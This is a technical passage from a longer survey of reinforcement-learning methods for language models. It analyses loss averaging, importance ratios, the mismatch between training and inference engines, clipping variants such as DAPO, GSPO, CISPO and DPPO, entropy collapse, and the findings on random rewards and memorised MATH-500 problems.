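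Other experiments also suggest that variation in length matters. *ARLArena* (2026) trained 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 models on four agent tasks and found that switching from the token mean to the per-response mean lowered the average score from 46.2 to 39.2. The largest drop was in mathematics, where lengths varied most and the chance of solving an AIME problem within four attempts fell from 50.0% to 27.6%. But success in ALFWorld, a text-based game about household tasks, rose from 62.4% to 72.6%. *Part I* found that the token mean worked better for the Qwen3-8B base model, while the per-response mean worked better on most datasets for the version trained to follow instructions.

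Nohara and colleagues suggest that this difference may arise from how much response lengths vary for the same prompt. Their standard deviation was 1.10 times the mean for Qwen3-1.7B-Base, but only 0.45 times the mean for a model already trained to imitate a reasoning model's long answers. Training with per-response averaging was unstable on the base model and left its wrong answers much longer than its right ones, but it was stable on the other model.

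The best evidence for per-response averaging comes from He and colleagues, who used the same advantages with every divisor. On the Countdown number puzzle, Qwen2.5-3B reached 81.1% with the per-response mean, 80.0% with the token mean and 78.1% with a constant divisor. With a higher length limit, the scores were 87.4%, 84.1% and 81.9%. On mathematics, the three methods differed by at most 0.7 points for either model size. Responses often hit the length limit on Countdown, so a few very long ones could dominate an update that counts every token equally. These results support the argument that reducing noise can be worth some bias.

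*Agent Lightning v1.0* (2026) defends a form of per-response averaging for agents. Its training system may split one attempt at a task into several samples for incidental reasons, such as converting text back into tokens differently. Averaging over samples would give more weight to attempts that were split into more samples. The paper therefore averages over all the tokens in each attempt, then over attempts. This stops the number of samples from affecting an attempt's weight, but so would dividing by a constant, and the paper's method still gives long failed attempts a smaller penalty per token than short ones.

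Dividing by length may hardly matter when answers are short. In the GSM8K experiment, Hou replaced only the length division with a constant and found no difference clearly larger than the variation between seeds. In the standard run, which kept the division, average length grew from about 107 tokens to 136 with one seed and 126 with the other.

*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025), a study that used more than 400,000 hours of processor time, concludes that the way a program combines token losses mainly affects how efficiently a run uses computation and has little effect on the accuracy the run eventually approaches. Most runs stop before they reach that ceiling, so efficiency still matters. Accuracy also doesn't measure the length of answers, so to detect this bias a trainer has to measure the lengths of wrong and right answers separately.

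## How importance ratios and clipping alter the update

The differences covered so far would all remain even if a run made only one update per batch, on samples from exactly the policy being updated. Most large runs train on samples from an older policy, and even their newest samples come from software that computes slightly different probabilities than the training program does. GRPO multiplies each token's gradient by an importance ratio to correct for old samples, but this corrects only part of the error. Clipping then removes some tokens' gradients altogether, which adds its own bias.

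### Why runs train on old samples

Generating a batch takes as long as generating its longest response. Adding processors doesn't shorten that time, as Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2025) point out in *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs*. But extra processors can generate more responses at once, so developers often sample a large batch, split it into minibatches and make one update on each. In the main run of *DAPO* (2025), each batch had 8,192 responses, 16 for each of 512 prompts, and the program made 16 updates on 512 responses each. It used each response once, but only the first 512 came from the policy it was updating. By the last minibatch, the policy had been updated 15 times since the responses were generated.

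In asynchronous training, the model that generates the responses also lags behind the one being updated. If new parameters arrive midway through a response, different versions of the model generate its beginning and end.

### The exact correction and its variance

The gradient of expected reward is an average over responses from the current policy. Importance sampling turns it into an average over responses from the old one:

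$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[R(x,y)\big]=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{old}}}\left[\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y\mid x)}\,R(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\right]$$

If the old policy gave a response a probability of 10% and the current one gives it 20%, the response appears half as often in the old policy's samples as it would in the current policy's, so the importance ratio of 2 doubles its weight. The correction is exact as long as the old policy gave a nonzero probability to every response the current policy can produce.

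The trouble is that a response's ratio is the product of its tokens' ratios. Suppose each token's ratio varies around 1 with a standard deviation of only 5%, whatever text comes before it. The mean square of the whole-response ratio is then $1.0025^T$ for a response of $T$ tokens. Dividing the number of samples by this figure gives a standard estimate of how many equally weighted samples they are worth:

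| Response length | Mean square of the ratio | What 8,192 responses are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 100 tokens | 1.28 | about 6,400 |
| 1,000 tokens | 12.1 | about 670 |
| 10,000 tokens | 70 billion | less than one |

The importance ratio still averages 1 for responses of 10,000 tokens, but a typical response has a ratio of about 0.000004. The average depends on extremely rare responses with enormous ratios. A training run would almost never sample one, and if it did, that response would dominate the update.

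### What per-token ratios leave out

GRPO multiplies each token's score by that token's own ratio, $\rho_t$, instead of the product of all the ratios. Zheng, Lin and colleagues justify this as a first-order approximation. Write each ratio as $\rho_t=1+\delta_t$. If every $\delta_t$ is small,

$$\prod_{t=1}^{T}(1+\delta_t)\approx 1+\sum_{t=1}^{T}\delta_t$$

because the remaining terms are products of two or more small numbers. Differentiating the right-hand side gives the per-token rule. The rule is exact when the two policies are equal and becomes less accurate as they separate.

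For each token, the approximation drops the ratios of the earlier and later tokens. The earlier ratios would correct for how likely the current policy is to reach that point in the text, and the later ones for how it would continue. *Regularized Score Centering* (Bai, Ye and colleagues, 2026) emphasises that, without the later ratios, the update values each token by what happened when the old policy finished the response.

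For example, a solution might start with algebra or with trial and error. Under the old policy, algebra leads to a right answer 30% of the time and trial and error 50%. Updates on earlier minibatches then teach the model to finish the algebra properly, and its success rate rises to 70%. The true gradient now favours starting with algebra. With per-token ratios, the update at the first token still reflects the old 30% success rate, so it favours trial and error until the program samples a new batch. A policy rarely changes this much within one batch, but small changes to thousands of later tokens can have a similar effect.

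Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, bound the error. Let $D$ be the largest total variation between the two policies' next-token distributions at any point in any response, meaning the amount of probability that has moved from some tokens to others. For rewards between 0 and 1, the per-token surrogate misjudges the change in expected reward by at most

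$$2\,T(T-1)\,D^2$$

For responses of 1,000 tokens, the bound is 0.02 if $D$ is 0.01%. If $D$ is 0.1%, the bound is 2, which guarantees nothing because expected reward can't change by more than 1. This is a worst case, and training can succeed even when the bound is far too large to guarantee anything. But the bound grows with the square of response length, which explains why long reasoning makes old samples riskier.

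### Two engines, two sets of probabilities

Even with one update per batch, the samples come from a policy slightly different from the one being trained. Most systems generate text with one program, such as vLLM or SGLang, and compute gradients with another, such as FSDP or Megatron. Both programs load the same parameters, but they do arithmetic in different orders and sometimes at different precision, so rounding errors give the same token different probabilities.

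Yao, Liu and colleagues drew attention to the problem in August 2025. In a 32-billion-parameter model, they found tokens with a probability of 1 in the generation engine and 0 in the training engine. Such cases are rare. *Diagnosing Training Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) likewise reports that the difference between the two engines' probabilities is small on average in each batch but can reach 1.0.

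Write $\mu_{\text{old}}$ for the probabilities in the generation engine and $\pi_{\text{old}}$ for those that the training engine computes from the same parameters. Zheng, Lin and colleagues split the correct token ratio into two factors:

$$\frac{\pi_\theta}{\mu_{\text{old}}}=\underbrace{\frac{\pi_{\text{old}}}{\mu_{\text{old}}}}_{\text{engine mismatch}}\times\underbrace{\frac{\pi_\theta}{\pi_{\text{old}}}}_{\text{age of the sample}}$$

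GRPO code usually uses the training engine to compute both probabilities in the importance ratio, so the ratio includes only the second factor. That factor is 1 at the first update, which makes the run appear to be on-policy when it isn't.

The problem is worst in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through a few of many sub-networks, called experts. A tiny rounding difference can change which experts the model uses, and parameter updates change this too. Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) found in *Group Sequence Policy Optimization* that after one update to a 30-billion-parameter model, about 10% of the experts activated for the same response were different.

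The mismatch can make training collapse. Zheng, Lin and colleagues trained a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model with one update per batch. As a stress test, they generated text at 8-bit precision and trained at 16-bit. Training was stable when they included the first factor but soon collapsed when they left it out.

### Remedies for the mismatch

**Truncated ratios.** Yao and colleagues multiply each token's gradient by the missing factor, capped at a constant $C$:

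$$\min\left(\frac{\pi_{\text{old}}}{\mu_{\text{old}}},\,C\right)$$

The factor is capped because its exact value can be huge. In *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found that, for a trained mixture-of-experts model, their bound on the noise of the exactly corrected gradient was more than 20 times the bound for the uncorrected one.

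They also show that a fixed cap mainly affects tokens the model is unsure of. If the training engine gives a token twice the odds that the other engine does, the ratio is 1.5 when the training engine's probability is 50%, but only 1.01 when it is 99%. They therefore use a cap of $1+\lambda(1-p)$, where $\lambda$ is a constant, which tightens as the training engine's probability $p$ rises. This cap gave the highest average over five mathematics benchmarks on all three models they trained.

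A per-token factor still leaves out the earlier and later tokens. In *When Speed Kills Stability*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) instead compute the mismatch for the whole response and discard responses where it is too large.

*Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* (Qi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) traces this mismatch to BF16, the usual 16-bit number format. BF16 covers a very wide range of magnitudes but has little precision. The next number above 1 is 1.0078 in BF16, compared with 1.00098 in FP16, an older 16-bit format. Switching to FP16 made the whole-response mismatch about 24 times smaller.

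They compared the remedies on 1,460 mathematics problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter model already solved between 20% and 80% of the time, so a sound method should approach 100% on them. They made four updates per batch. The table shows the highest training accuracy in each case, with two figures where they report two training libraries separately.

| Method | Peak training accuracy | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
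| GRPO in BF16, no correction | 73%, 84% | collapsed |
| With truncated per-token ratios | 82%, 88% | collapsed later |
| With whole-response masking | 95% | stable but slow |
| FP16, plain importance-weighted gradient | 99% | stable |

With FP16, the differences between algorithms almost disappeared. The format's narrow range requires rescaling the loss to keep small gradients from rounding to zero, and very large models may overflow it. A run with corrected ratios improves the policy as the training engine computes it, but users get the policy as the generation engine computes it. FP16 also closes this gap by bringing the two engines' results together.

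*MiniMax-M1* (2025) describes a narrower fix of the same kind, computing the model's output layer in 32-bit precision. The reward did not rise until the developers made this change, which raised the correlation between the engines' probabilities from roughly 0.9 to 0.99. *Beyond Precision* (2026) found that ratio corrections sometimes only postpone a collapse, so it favours changing the learning-rate schedule instead.

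**Fixed expert routing.** The training engine can reuse recorded expert choices for each token in later updates. These can be its own choices under the old policy or, as *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers* (2025) proposes, those of the generation engine. Both options make the ratios steadier, but training then improves a policy with fixed expert choices, while the deployed model will select its own experts. According to *PR2* (2026), the recorded choices also become outdated after a few updates.

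Zheng, Lin and colleagues found the trade-off in their runs. With one update per batch, reusing the generation engine's choices reduced the mismatch but didn't improve the model. With two updates, reusing the training engine's choices worked better, perhaps because that leaves the policy unchanged at the first update. With four or eight updates, reusing the generation engine's choices worked better.

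### Which gradients clipping removes

Clipping deals with the second factor, the age of the sample. GRPO's loss contains $\min(\rho A,\bar\rho A)$, where $\bar\rho$ is the clipped ratio. Where the minimum is $\rho A$, its derivative is $\rho A$ times the token's score. Where the minimum is $\bar\rho A$ and $\rho$ is outside the limits, the expression is constant and its derivative is zero. With $\varepsilon=0.2$, the multiplier on the score is:

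| Advantage | Ratio below 0.8 | Ratio from 0.8 to 1.2 | Ratio above 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | $\rho A$ | $\rho A$ | 0 |
| Negative | 0 | $\rho A$ | $\rho A$ |

Clipping removes a token's gradient only when its probability has already moved past a limit in the direction the advantage favours. If a token in a right answer has become less likely, it keeps its gradient, which pulls the probability back up. For a token in a wrong answer, the downward push grows with the probability ratio and has no upper bound, so a token whose probability has risen fivefold gets five times the usual push.

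At the first update on a batch, every ratio is 1 and clipping has no effect, provided the training engine computes both probabilities. *DAPO*'s schedule uses each response once, so a token's ratio changes only because updates on other responses have changed the shared parameters.

Clipping doesn't keep the ratio inside the limits. A token in a right answer with a ratio of 1.19 still gets its full gradient, and if the step raises its log-probability by 0.2, the ratio rises to 1.45. The token's gradient is then zero, so it does nothing to bring the ratio back down. Updates on other tokens can raise the ratio further, and so can the optimiser's momentum, which carries part of earlier gradients into later steps.

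The clipped surrogate can stop rising before expected reward does. In a simple example, a prompt has two single-token answers with advantages of 0.5 and −0.5, and the old policy gives each a probability of 50%. The surrogate rises with the good answer's probability until that probability reaches 60%, where the two ratios hit the clipping limits of 1.2 and 0.8. Above 60% the surrogate is flat, so a policy that is right 60% of the time gets the same value as one that is always right, even though expected reward keeps rising until the probability reaches 100%. The program can raise the probability further only with a new batch.

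### Why rare tokens reach the limit first

The limits apply to relative changes, so they allow common tokens much larger moves than rare ones. With $\varepsilon=0.2$:

| Old probability | In a right answer, gradient vanishes above | In a wrong answer, gradient vanishes below |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.012 | 0.008 |
| 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.48 |
| 0.90 | never | 0.72 |

With an upper clipping limit of 1.2 on the importance ratio, a token in a correct answer that starts with probability 0.60 can gain 0.12 before it loses its gradient, 60 times as much as a token that starts at 0.01. A token that starts above about 0.83 can never reach the limit, because 1.2 times its probability is more than 1.

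*DAPO* reports that the tokens reaching the upper limit had a mean probability below 0.2. In the first experiments for *MiniMax-M1*, the clipped tokens included words such as "However" and "Wait", which often mark the point where a model reconsiders its approach. The base model rarely used these words, so a single update pushed their importance ratios past the limit, and they contributed nothing to the other 15 updates on the batch.

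### How the variants change the update

*DAPO* raises the upper clipping limit on the importance ratio from 1.2 to 1.28 and leaves the lower one at 0.8. The expected update then includes more of the gradient that makes rare tokens more likely, though a token that starts with probability 0.01 still loses that gradient once its probability passes 0.0128. The change is meant to keep the model's answers varied, which the next section discusses. Adding it raised accuracy on AIME 2024 from 36% to 38%, while all of *DAPO*'s changes together raised it from 30% to 50%.

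**Whole-response ratios.** Group Sequence Policy Optimization (GSPO), the method of Zheng, Liu and colleagues, clips entire responses using the ratio

$$s=\left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/|y|}$$

Zheng and colleagues argue that a per-token ratio can't correct for old samples because it relies on a single sample from each next-token distribution. But a single sample makes the correction noisy without biasing it, and the noise averages out over a batch. Five months later, Zheng, Lin and colleagues defended per-token ratios as a first-order approximation.

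GSPO does not apply the exact correction either. The exponent $1/|y|$ makes $s$ the geometric mean of the token ratios. For a response of 1,000 tokens, an exact ratio of 10 gives an $s$ of 1.002, and an exact ratio of 0.1 gives 0.998. Apart from the responses that clipping removes, GSPO's expected update is therefore close to an update without importance weights. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) tested this on a 30-billion-parameter model, and the reward curves with and without GSPO's weights mostly overlapped.

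GSPO's clipping limits are correspondingly tight, at 0.9997 and 1.0004. It clips about 100 times as many tokens as GRPO, yet in the experiments of Zheng, Liu and colleagues it learned faster and trained a mixture-of-experts model without fixed routing. *Trajectory-Aware Policy Optimization* (2026) notes the drawback that clipping a response removes all its tokens from the update, including those whose probabilities have hardly changed. It also notes that large changes within an accepted response can average out and so escape clipping.

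**Clipped weights.** *MiniMax-M1* introduced CISPO, which limits the weight and keeps the gradient. Its loss for one token is

$$-\,\mathrm{sg}\big(\min(\rho,\,c)\big)\,A\,\log\pi_\theta$$

where sg is the stop-gradient, as before, and $c$ is the cap. As Lambert explains, every token still gets a gradient in proportion to its advantage, and the cap only bounds how far the ratio can amplify it. Trained on the same data as *DAPO*, a 32-billion-parameter model matched *DAPO*'s AIME 2024 accuracy in half the steps. MiniMax, the company behind the method, still used it for *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026).

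Adding the same amount to every possible next token's advantage changes the expected update when the token ratio is capped, whereas with the full ratio it averages out, as a baseline should. Suppose a token's probability has risen from 0.1 to 0.2, so its ratio is 2, and the cap is 1.28. The average ratio-weighted score with respect to this token's logit, the raw output that sets its probability, is then −0.058 instead of zero. If the response is already likely to be right at this point, the average advantage is positive and the extra term pulls the token back towards its old probability, but if the response is probably wrong, the term pushes the token's probability even further up.

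Bai and colleagues build on score centring, which subtracts the average weighted score at each point in the text. Centring can't fix the dependence on the old policy's continuations, so they add a reverse-KL penalty that keeps the current policy near the one that generated the samples. Their method, with truncated ratios, did best on all six agent tasks they tested.

**Limits on absolute change.** Qi, Zhou and colleagues propose Divergence Proximal Policy Optimization (DPPO), which keeps the direction rule of PPO's clip but replaces the ratio test. In its simplest form, DPPO removes a gradient only if the token's probability has changed by more than a fixed amount, such as 0.15. A rise from 0.0001 to 0.01 has a ratio of 100 but changes the probability by less than 0.01, so DPPO permits it. A fall from 0.99 to 0.80 has a ratio of 0.81, which is within GRPO's limits, but changes the probability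 by 0.19, so DPPO stops it.

The next table compares the methods on four tokens, with advantages of 1 for right answers and −1 for wrong ones. It leaves out any division by length. The cap for CISPO and the limit for DPPO are illustrative.

| Method | Right, 0.01 to 0.0125 | Right, 0.01 to 0.02 | Wrong, 0.99 to 0.80 | Wrong, 0.01 to 0.005 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token ratio, no limit | 1.25 | 2 | −0.81 | −0.5 |
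| GRPO, 0.8 to 1.2 | 0 | 0 | −0.81 | 0 |
| DAPO, 0.8 to 1.28 | 1.25 | 0 | −0.81 | 0 |
| GSPO | about 1, or 0 | about 1, or 0 | about −1, or 0 | about −1, or 0 |
| CISPO, cap 1.28 | 1.25 | 1.28 | −0.81 | −0.5 |
| DPPO, limit 0.15 | 1.25 | 2 | 0 | −0.5 |

### Which limits prevent collapse

To find which updates destabilise training, Qi, Zhou and colleagues started from an unstable run with per-token ratios and no clipping, using the same 1,460 problems as in the precision experiments. They blocked only updates that would further lower the probability of a token in a wrong answer after it had already fallen by at least 0.5. These were at most 0.5% of updates, but blocking them was enough to stabilise training. When they raised the threshold to 0.8, training remained unstable. This suggests that most of GRPO's clipping, which affects rare tokens, isn't what keeps a run stable.

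The choice of policy to measure the change from also mattered. verl's documentation describes a common arrangement with three policies: the one that generated the samples, the one that clipping measures from, and the current one. The second is often the old policy, with its probabilities recomputed by the training engine. In tests by Qi, Zhou and colleagues, training collapsed when the change was measured from these recomputed probabilities, even with DPPO's limit. Using the generation engine's probabilities avoided the collapse and made the recomputation unnecessary, which saved about a quarter of the training compute.

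DPPO stayed stable and learned faster than GRPO with *DAPO*'s limits in all five of the DPPO paper's larger comparisons. At least two papers from June 2026 build on DPPO. One of them, *Beyond Uniform Token-Level Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026), criticises DPPO for applying the same limit at every position in a response.

Training with CISPO collapsed in some of these tests, although MiniMax has used it for several models. The engine mismatch may explain the difference. It grew before the runs collapsed, whereas MiniMax had already reduced it with the 32-bit output layer. *MiniMax-M1* still produced garbled text at the ends of long responses late in training, and lowering the cap was one of the fixes.

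The number of updates per batch also affects stability. Zheng, Lin and colleagues varied it while keeping 1,024 responses in each update. With one update per batch, the importance-weighted gradient was stable without clipping or fixed routing. With two or four, training collapsed early if either clipping or fixed routing was left out. With eight, training stayed stable only when the routing was fixed to the generation engine's. The runs that stayed stable all reached similar peak accuracy, so the extra updates could save time but didn't produce a better model.

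## What clipping does to the variety of a model's answers

Clipping mostly affects rare tokens, so its limits on the importance ratio change how varied a model's answers are. The upper limit makes the policy more predictable, and the lower limit makes it less so. Some researchers have also credited clipping with a large rise in test scores when the rewards are random, but the evidence for that is weak.

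The usual measure of variety is entropy. At one position in a response it is

$$H=-\sum_a\pi(a)\log\pi(a)$$

where $a$ runs over the possible next tokens. Entropy is zero when the model is certain of the next token and 0.69 when it gives two tokens 50% each. In many RL runs the average entropy falls close to zero early in training, which researchers call entropy collapse. The model then answers a prompt in nearly the same way every time, so more groups fall silent and training has less to learn from. The developers of *DAPO* raised the upper clipping limit to counter this.

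### Three parts of the change in entropy

In *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2025) work out how each clipping limit affects entropy. Let $u=-\log\pi(a)$ be a token's surprise, which is large for rare tokens. Entropy, $H$, is the average surprise. Making a token slightly more likely raises entropy if $u>H$ and lowers it if $u<H$.

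Clipping cancels some of these pushes. When a token with a negative advantage has fallen past the lower limit, cancelling its downward push has the same effect as adding an equal upward one. When a token with a positive advantage has risen past the upper limit, cancelling its upward push is like adding a downward one. For a small step of size $\eta$, the change in entropy at one position is therefore proportional to

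$$\eta\Big(\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[A(u-H)\big]}_{\text{reward}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[A^-(u-H)\,\mathbf 1_{\rho<1-\varepsilon_{\text{low}}}\big]}_{\text{lower clip}}-\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[A^+(u-H)\,\mathbf 1_{\rho>1+\varepsilon_{\text{high}}}\big]}_{\text{upper clip}}\Big)$$

where $A^+$ is the advantage if it is positive and zero otherwise, $A^-$ is the size of a negative advantage, and $\mathbf 1$ is 1 when the condition holds and 0 when it doesn't. This version is for the natural policy gradient, which measures a step by how much it changes the probabilities. The ordinary gradient gives a similar formula with different weights on the tokens.

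The reward part lowers entropy when the rewarded tokens are already likely. Whether each of the two clipping parts raises or lowers entropy depends on which tokens reach the limits. Suppose the model gives one token 90% and ten others 1% each. The entropy is 0.56, the likely token's surprise is 0.11, and each rare token's is 4.61. With limits of 0.8 and 1.2, the likely token hardly ever reaches either limit (see the previous section), so nearly all the clipped tokens are rare. The lower limit then stops the rare tokens' probabilities from falling further, which raises entropy, and the upper limit stops them from rising further, which lowers entropy.

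### Why the signs depend on a few likely tokens

When a policy spreads its probability evenly, the upper limit can keep entropy up instead of lowering it. If two tokens start at 50% each and one rises to 65%, its ratio of 1.3 is past the upper limit, so clipping stops its rise. That token is already the likelier of the two, so a further rise would reduce entropy.

Park and colleagues prove the usual signs on the assumption that one token has almost all the probability, which for a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens means at least about 98.7%. Language models often meet this condition. When Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct answered GSM8K questions, its top token had a probability of at least 99% at 63% of positions before RL and at 86% after 360 steps. But the proof doesn't cover positions where several continuations are plausible, and those matter most for variety. It also applies only to a simplified policy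 with separate parameters for every position.

To check that the shape of the distribution matters, the researchers trained a Qwen2.5-1.5B model with randomly initialised weights, whose policy is close to uniform, on random rewards. Clipping almost never happened with the usual limits, so they tightened both to within 2% of 1. The model's entropy varied by less than 0.0001 over 30 epochs. This fits the theory but is a weak test, because the policy barely moved.

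In a more direct experiment, Park and colleagues updated a trained 3-billion-parameter model once on a batch, using AdamW, the standard optimiser. They then made four copies of the model and the optimiser's state, and made the next update with neither clipping limit, only the lower one, only the upper one, or both. The lower limit raised entropy by about 0.0006, and the upper limit lowered it by about 0.0015. The copies were otherwise identical, so clipping must have caused these differences.

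The effects also appeared over whole runs. With true rewards on GSM8K, removing the upper limit left Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with higher entropy, and removing the lower limit left it with lower entropy. Llama models showed the same pattern, and it persisted under a weak KL penalty. Learning to avoid wrong answers also contributes to entropy collapse, which is why, without the upper limit, entropy rose when the rewards were random but still fell when they were true.

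### Variety and pass@k

High entropy is useful only if some of the extra variety leads to right answers. Pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ sampled answers is right, helps measure this. Suppose one model always solves half the problems and never solves the others, while a second model solves every problem half the time. Both have an average accuracy of 50%, but pass@32 is 50% for the first and almost 100% for the second.

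Pass@k also rises when a model becomes more accurate, so it needs to be compared with average accuracy. Random guessing can produce a high pass@k too. If a random guess is right 5% of the time, at least one of 32 guesses is right 81% of the time.

Park and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on about 17,000 mathematics problems and tested it on AIME 2024, AIME 2025, AMC 2023 and MATH-500, a 500-problem subset of MATH. The table gives the averages over the four tests and the standard deviation across three runs.

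| Clipping | Pass@32 | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Limits of 0.8 and 1.2 | 53.5% ± 2.7 | 38.0% ± 1.0 |
| No lower limit | 50.2% ± 4.7 | 35.6% ± 1.8 |
| No upper limit | 58.5% ± 2.6 | 38.2% ± 3.1 |

Removing the upper clipping limit raised pass@32 by five points and left average accuracy about the same. Most of the gain came from the AIME tests, including AIME 2024, where pass@32 rose from 26.3% to 38.2%. Pass@32 fell slightly on MATH-500, but the three runs differed widely. Three runs per setting are too few to be sure of a five-point gain.

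They also tried 15 combinations of limits on GSM8K with a 3-billion-parameter model. Entropy varied smoothly over most of the range and was strongly associated with pass@32, but it had no clear relationship with average accuracy. Tightening the lower limit to 0.9 made entropy rise sharply, whatever the upper limit was. A trainer can therefore use the limits to adjust entropy, but only within a range they have to find by experiment.

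### Coin flips as rewards

In a normal run, the effects of clipping are hard to separate from those of the reward. Assigning rewards at random removes the reward's effects. If a fair coin flip decides whether each response gets 1 or 0, every policy has an expected reward of 0.5, so without a KL penalty the gradient of the written objective is zero.

Most of the discrepancies in earlier sections also disappear. The advantage $A$ no longer depends on the response, so for any weight $w(y)$ that the program applies to a response,

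$$\mathbb{E}\big[A\,w(y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]=\mathbb{E}[A]\;\mathbb{E}\big[w(y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]=0$$

Dividing by response length, for example, creates no average push. Clipping does, because it removes gradients according to the sign of the advantage. (This assumes that the run uses each response for only one update. Otherwise, the earlier updates make the current policy depend on that response's reward.)

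Above the upper limit, clipping cancels updates that would raise a token's probability and keeps those that would lower it. Below the lower limit, it does the reverse. With random rewards, clipping therefore pulls the probability back towards its old value once it passes either limit, but it pulls a rare token down more strongly than up. Suppose a token has a probability of 10% and its only alternative has 90%. If random updates shift its log-odds by 0.3 either way, its probability becomes 13.0% or 7.6%, both past a limit. The average pull on the log-odds is proportional to $\pi(1-\pi)$, where $\pi$ is the new probability. That value is 0.113 after the rise, when the pull is downward, and 0.070 after the fall, when it is upward. Over many such shifts, the rare token becomes less likely and entropy falls.

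Park and colleagues saw this decrease with clipping limits of 0.8 and 1.2 in small Qwen and Llama models, and with slightly tighter limits in an OLMo model. For the Qwen model, using a biased coin or drawing the rewards from a bell curve made no difference.

A change in a single run is much weaker evidence than a change in the average over many runs. Small random updates add up to a random walk, so a single run's score can rise or fall a long way by chance. The average score can also shift even if the updates to the parameters average to zero. If a model starts in a poor state, such as answering in an unfamiliar format, random changes may improve it more often than they harm it.

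### The gains on Qwen2.5-Math

Shao, Li and colleagues (*Spurious Rewards*, 2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO for 300 steps using coin-flip rewards. Its accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 points from 49.4%, compared with 29.1 points for true rewards. Even giving a reward of 1 with probability 0.001, which leaves about one prompt with a signal in each batch of 64, eventually raised accuracy by about as much as the coin flips did. Llama and OLMo models mostly failed to improve, and some got worse.

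The model's use of Python explains part of the result. Before training, it wrote Python code in 65% of its answers, although it could not run the code and had to predict the output. Answers with code were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the others. Training on random rewards raised the share of answers with code to 95.6%. If both accuracies had stayed the same, that shift would have added about 10 points to the model's score. Making the model begin every answer with a sentence about using Python raised its score by 15 points without any training.

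Shao and colleagues suggest that clipping favours whatever a model already does most often, and that in Qwen2.5-Math the most common behaviour happens to be the better one. They tested this by removing clipping in three ways. One disabled it in the code, and the other two changed the batch sizes so that the program made one update per batch. None of these runs improved reliably over 650 steps. But when they repeated the runs without clipping using other random seeds, the results varied widely and some runs reached high accuracy by chance, so a few runs of each kind can't establish that clipping made the difference.

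Shao and colleagues left the mechanism to future work in their original abstract. In the February 2026 revision, they attribute the amplification to clipping, but they also say the gains from random rewards do not reflect genuine improvements in capability.

Oertell, Zhan and colleagues used random rewards to compare RL algorithms on the same model. Leave-one-out REINFORCE and REBEL, a regression-based method, left accuracy flat, as the written objective implies. PPO and GRPO changed accuracy considerably, but GRPO raised it with one seed and lowered it with another. These opposite results seem more likely to come from drift than from a steady bias towards better answers. In a separate toy problem with two equally good choices, GRPO consistently favoured the choice that was more likely at the start, while REINFORCE showed no preference. This supports the claim that GRPO affects entropy, but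 it does not show any effect on mathematical ability.

### Memorised test problems

A different explanation is that the model's training data included the test problems. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. It completed 54.6% of the problems word for word, and its continuation contained the right answer for 53.6%. For Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 3.8% and 2.4%. On a benchmark released after Qwen2.5, neither model completed any problem word for word.

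They also found that the starting score was misleadingly low, because the base model does worse when the prompt includes the chat template, the markers that separate a user's message from the model's reply. Much of the apparent gain only brought the model back to the score it already had without the template.

Wu and colleagues generated random arithmetic expressions so that no model could have memorised the problems. True rewards, graded by how close the answer was to the correct one, steadily improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B until it beat the best of 16 attempts by the untrained model. Random rewards gave at most small, unstable gains on five-step calculations, and these faded on ten-step ones. Similarly, on AIME 2025, whose questions are newer than the models, Shao and colleagues found that rewards other than the true ones changed the score by between −0.4 and 4.5 points.

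This is good evidence that MATH-500 scores overstate what random rewards taught the model. It doesn't prove that memorisation was the whole cause, because the arithmetic problems are not only new but also require long decimal answers, and a model that rarely gets a problem right has few useful reasoning patterns for training to strengthen. Memorisation also doesn't rule out clipping as an explanation. Wu and colleagues themselves argue that memorised answers consist of high-probability tokens, which clipping then favours.

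### Is the clipping term too small?

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, dispute both explanations. They split the surrogate into an unclipped term and the correction from the upper clipping limit. For settings like those of Shao and colleagues, they prove that the unclipped term is typically at least 17 times as large as the correction. In their own runs, clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens. They conclude that clipping can't provide a meaningful learning signal.

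The bound doesn't justify that conclusion. It compares the typical sizes of the two terms, but with random rewards the larger one averages to zero. Random pushes accumulate with the square root of the number of updates, while a steady push accumulates in proportion to the number. A steady push one seventeenth as large would therefore match them after about 300 updates, and these runs make more than that. The bound also concerns the surrogate's value, but training follows its gradient. Clipping a token with a ratio of 1.25 reduces its contribution to the surrogate by only 4%, but removes its gradient.

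Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B repeatedly on random rewards, with and without clipping. Accuracy often rose without clipping and sometimes fell with it, the opposite of what Shao and colleagues had seen. Entropy changed more consistently, falling with clipping and rising without it.

A second-order calculation offers an explanation for the rise in entropy. For a policy with two choices, random updates without clipping lower average entropy if the more likely choice has a probability below 82.4%, and raise it if the probability is higher. When one choice already has nearly all the probability, entropy can't fall much further, so random updates mostly raise it.

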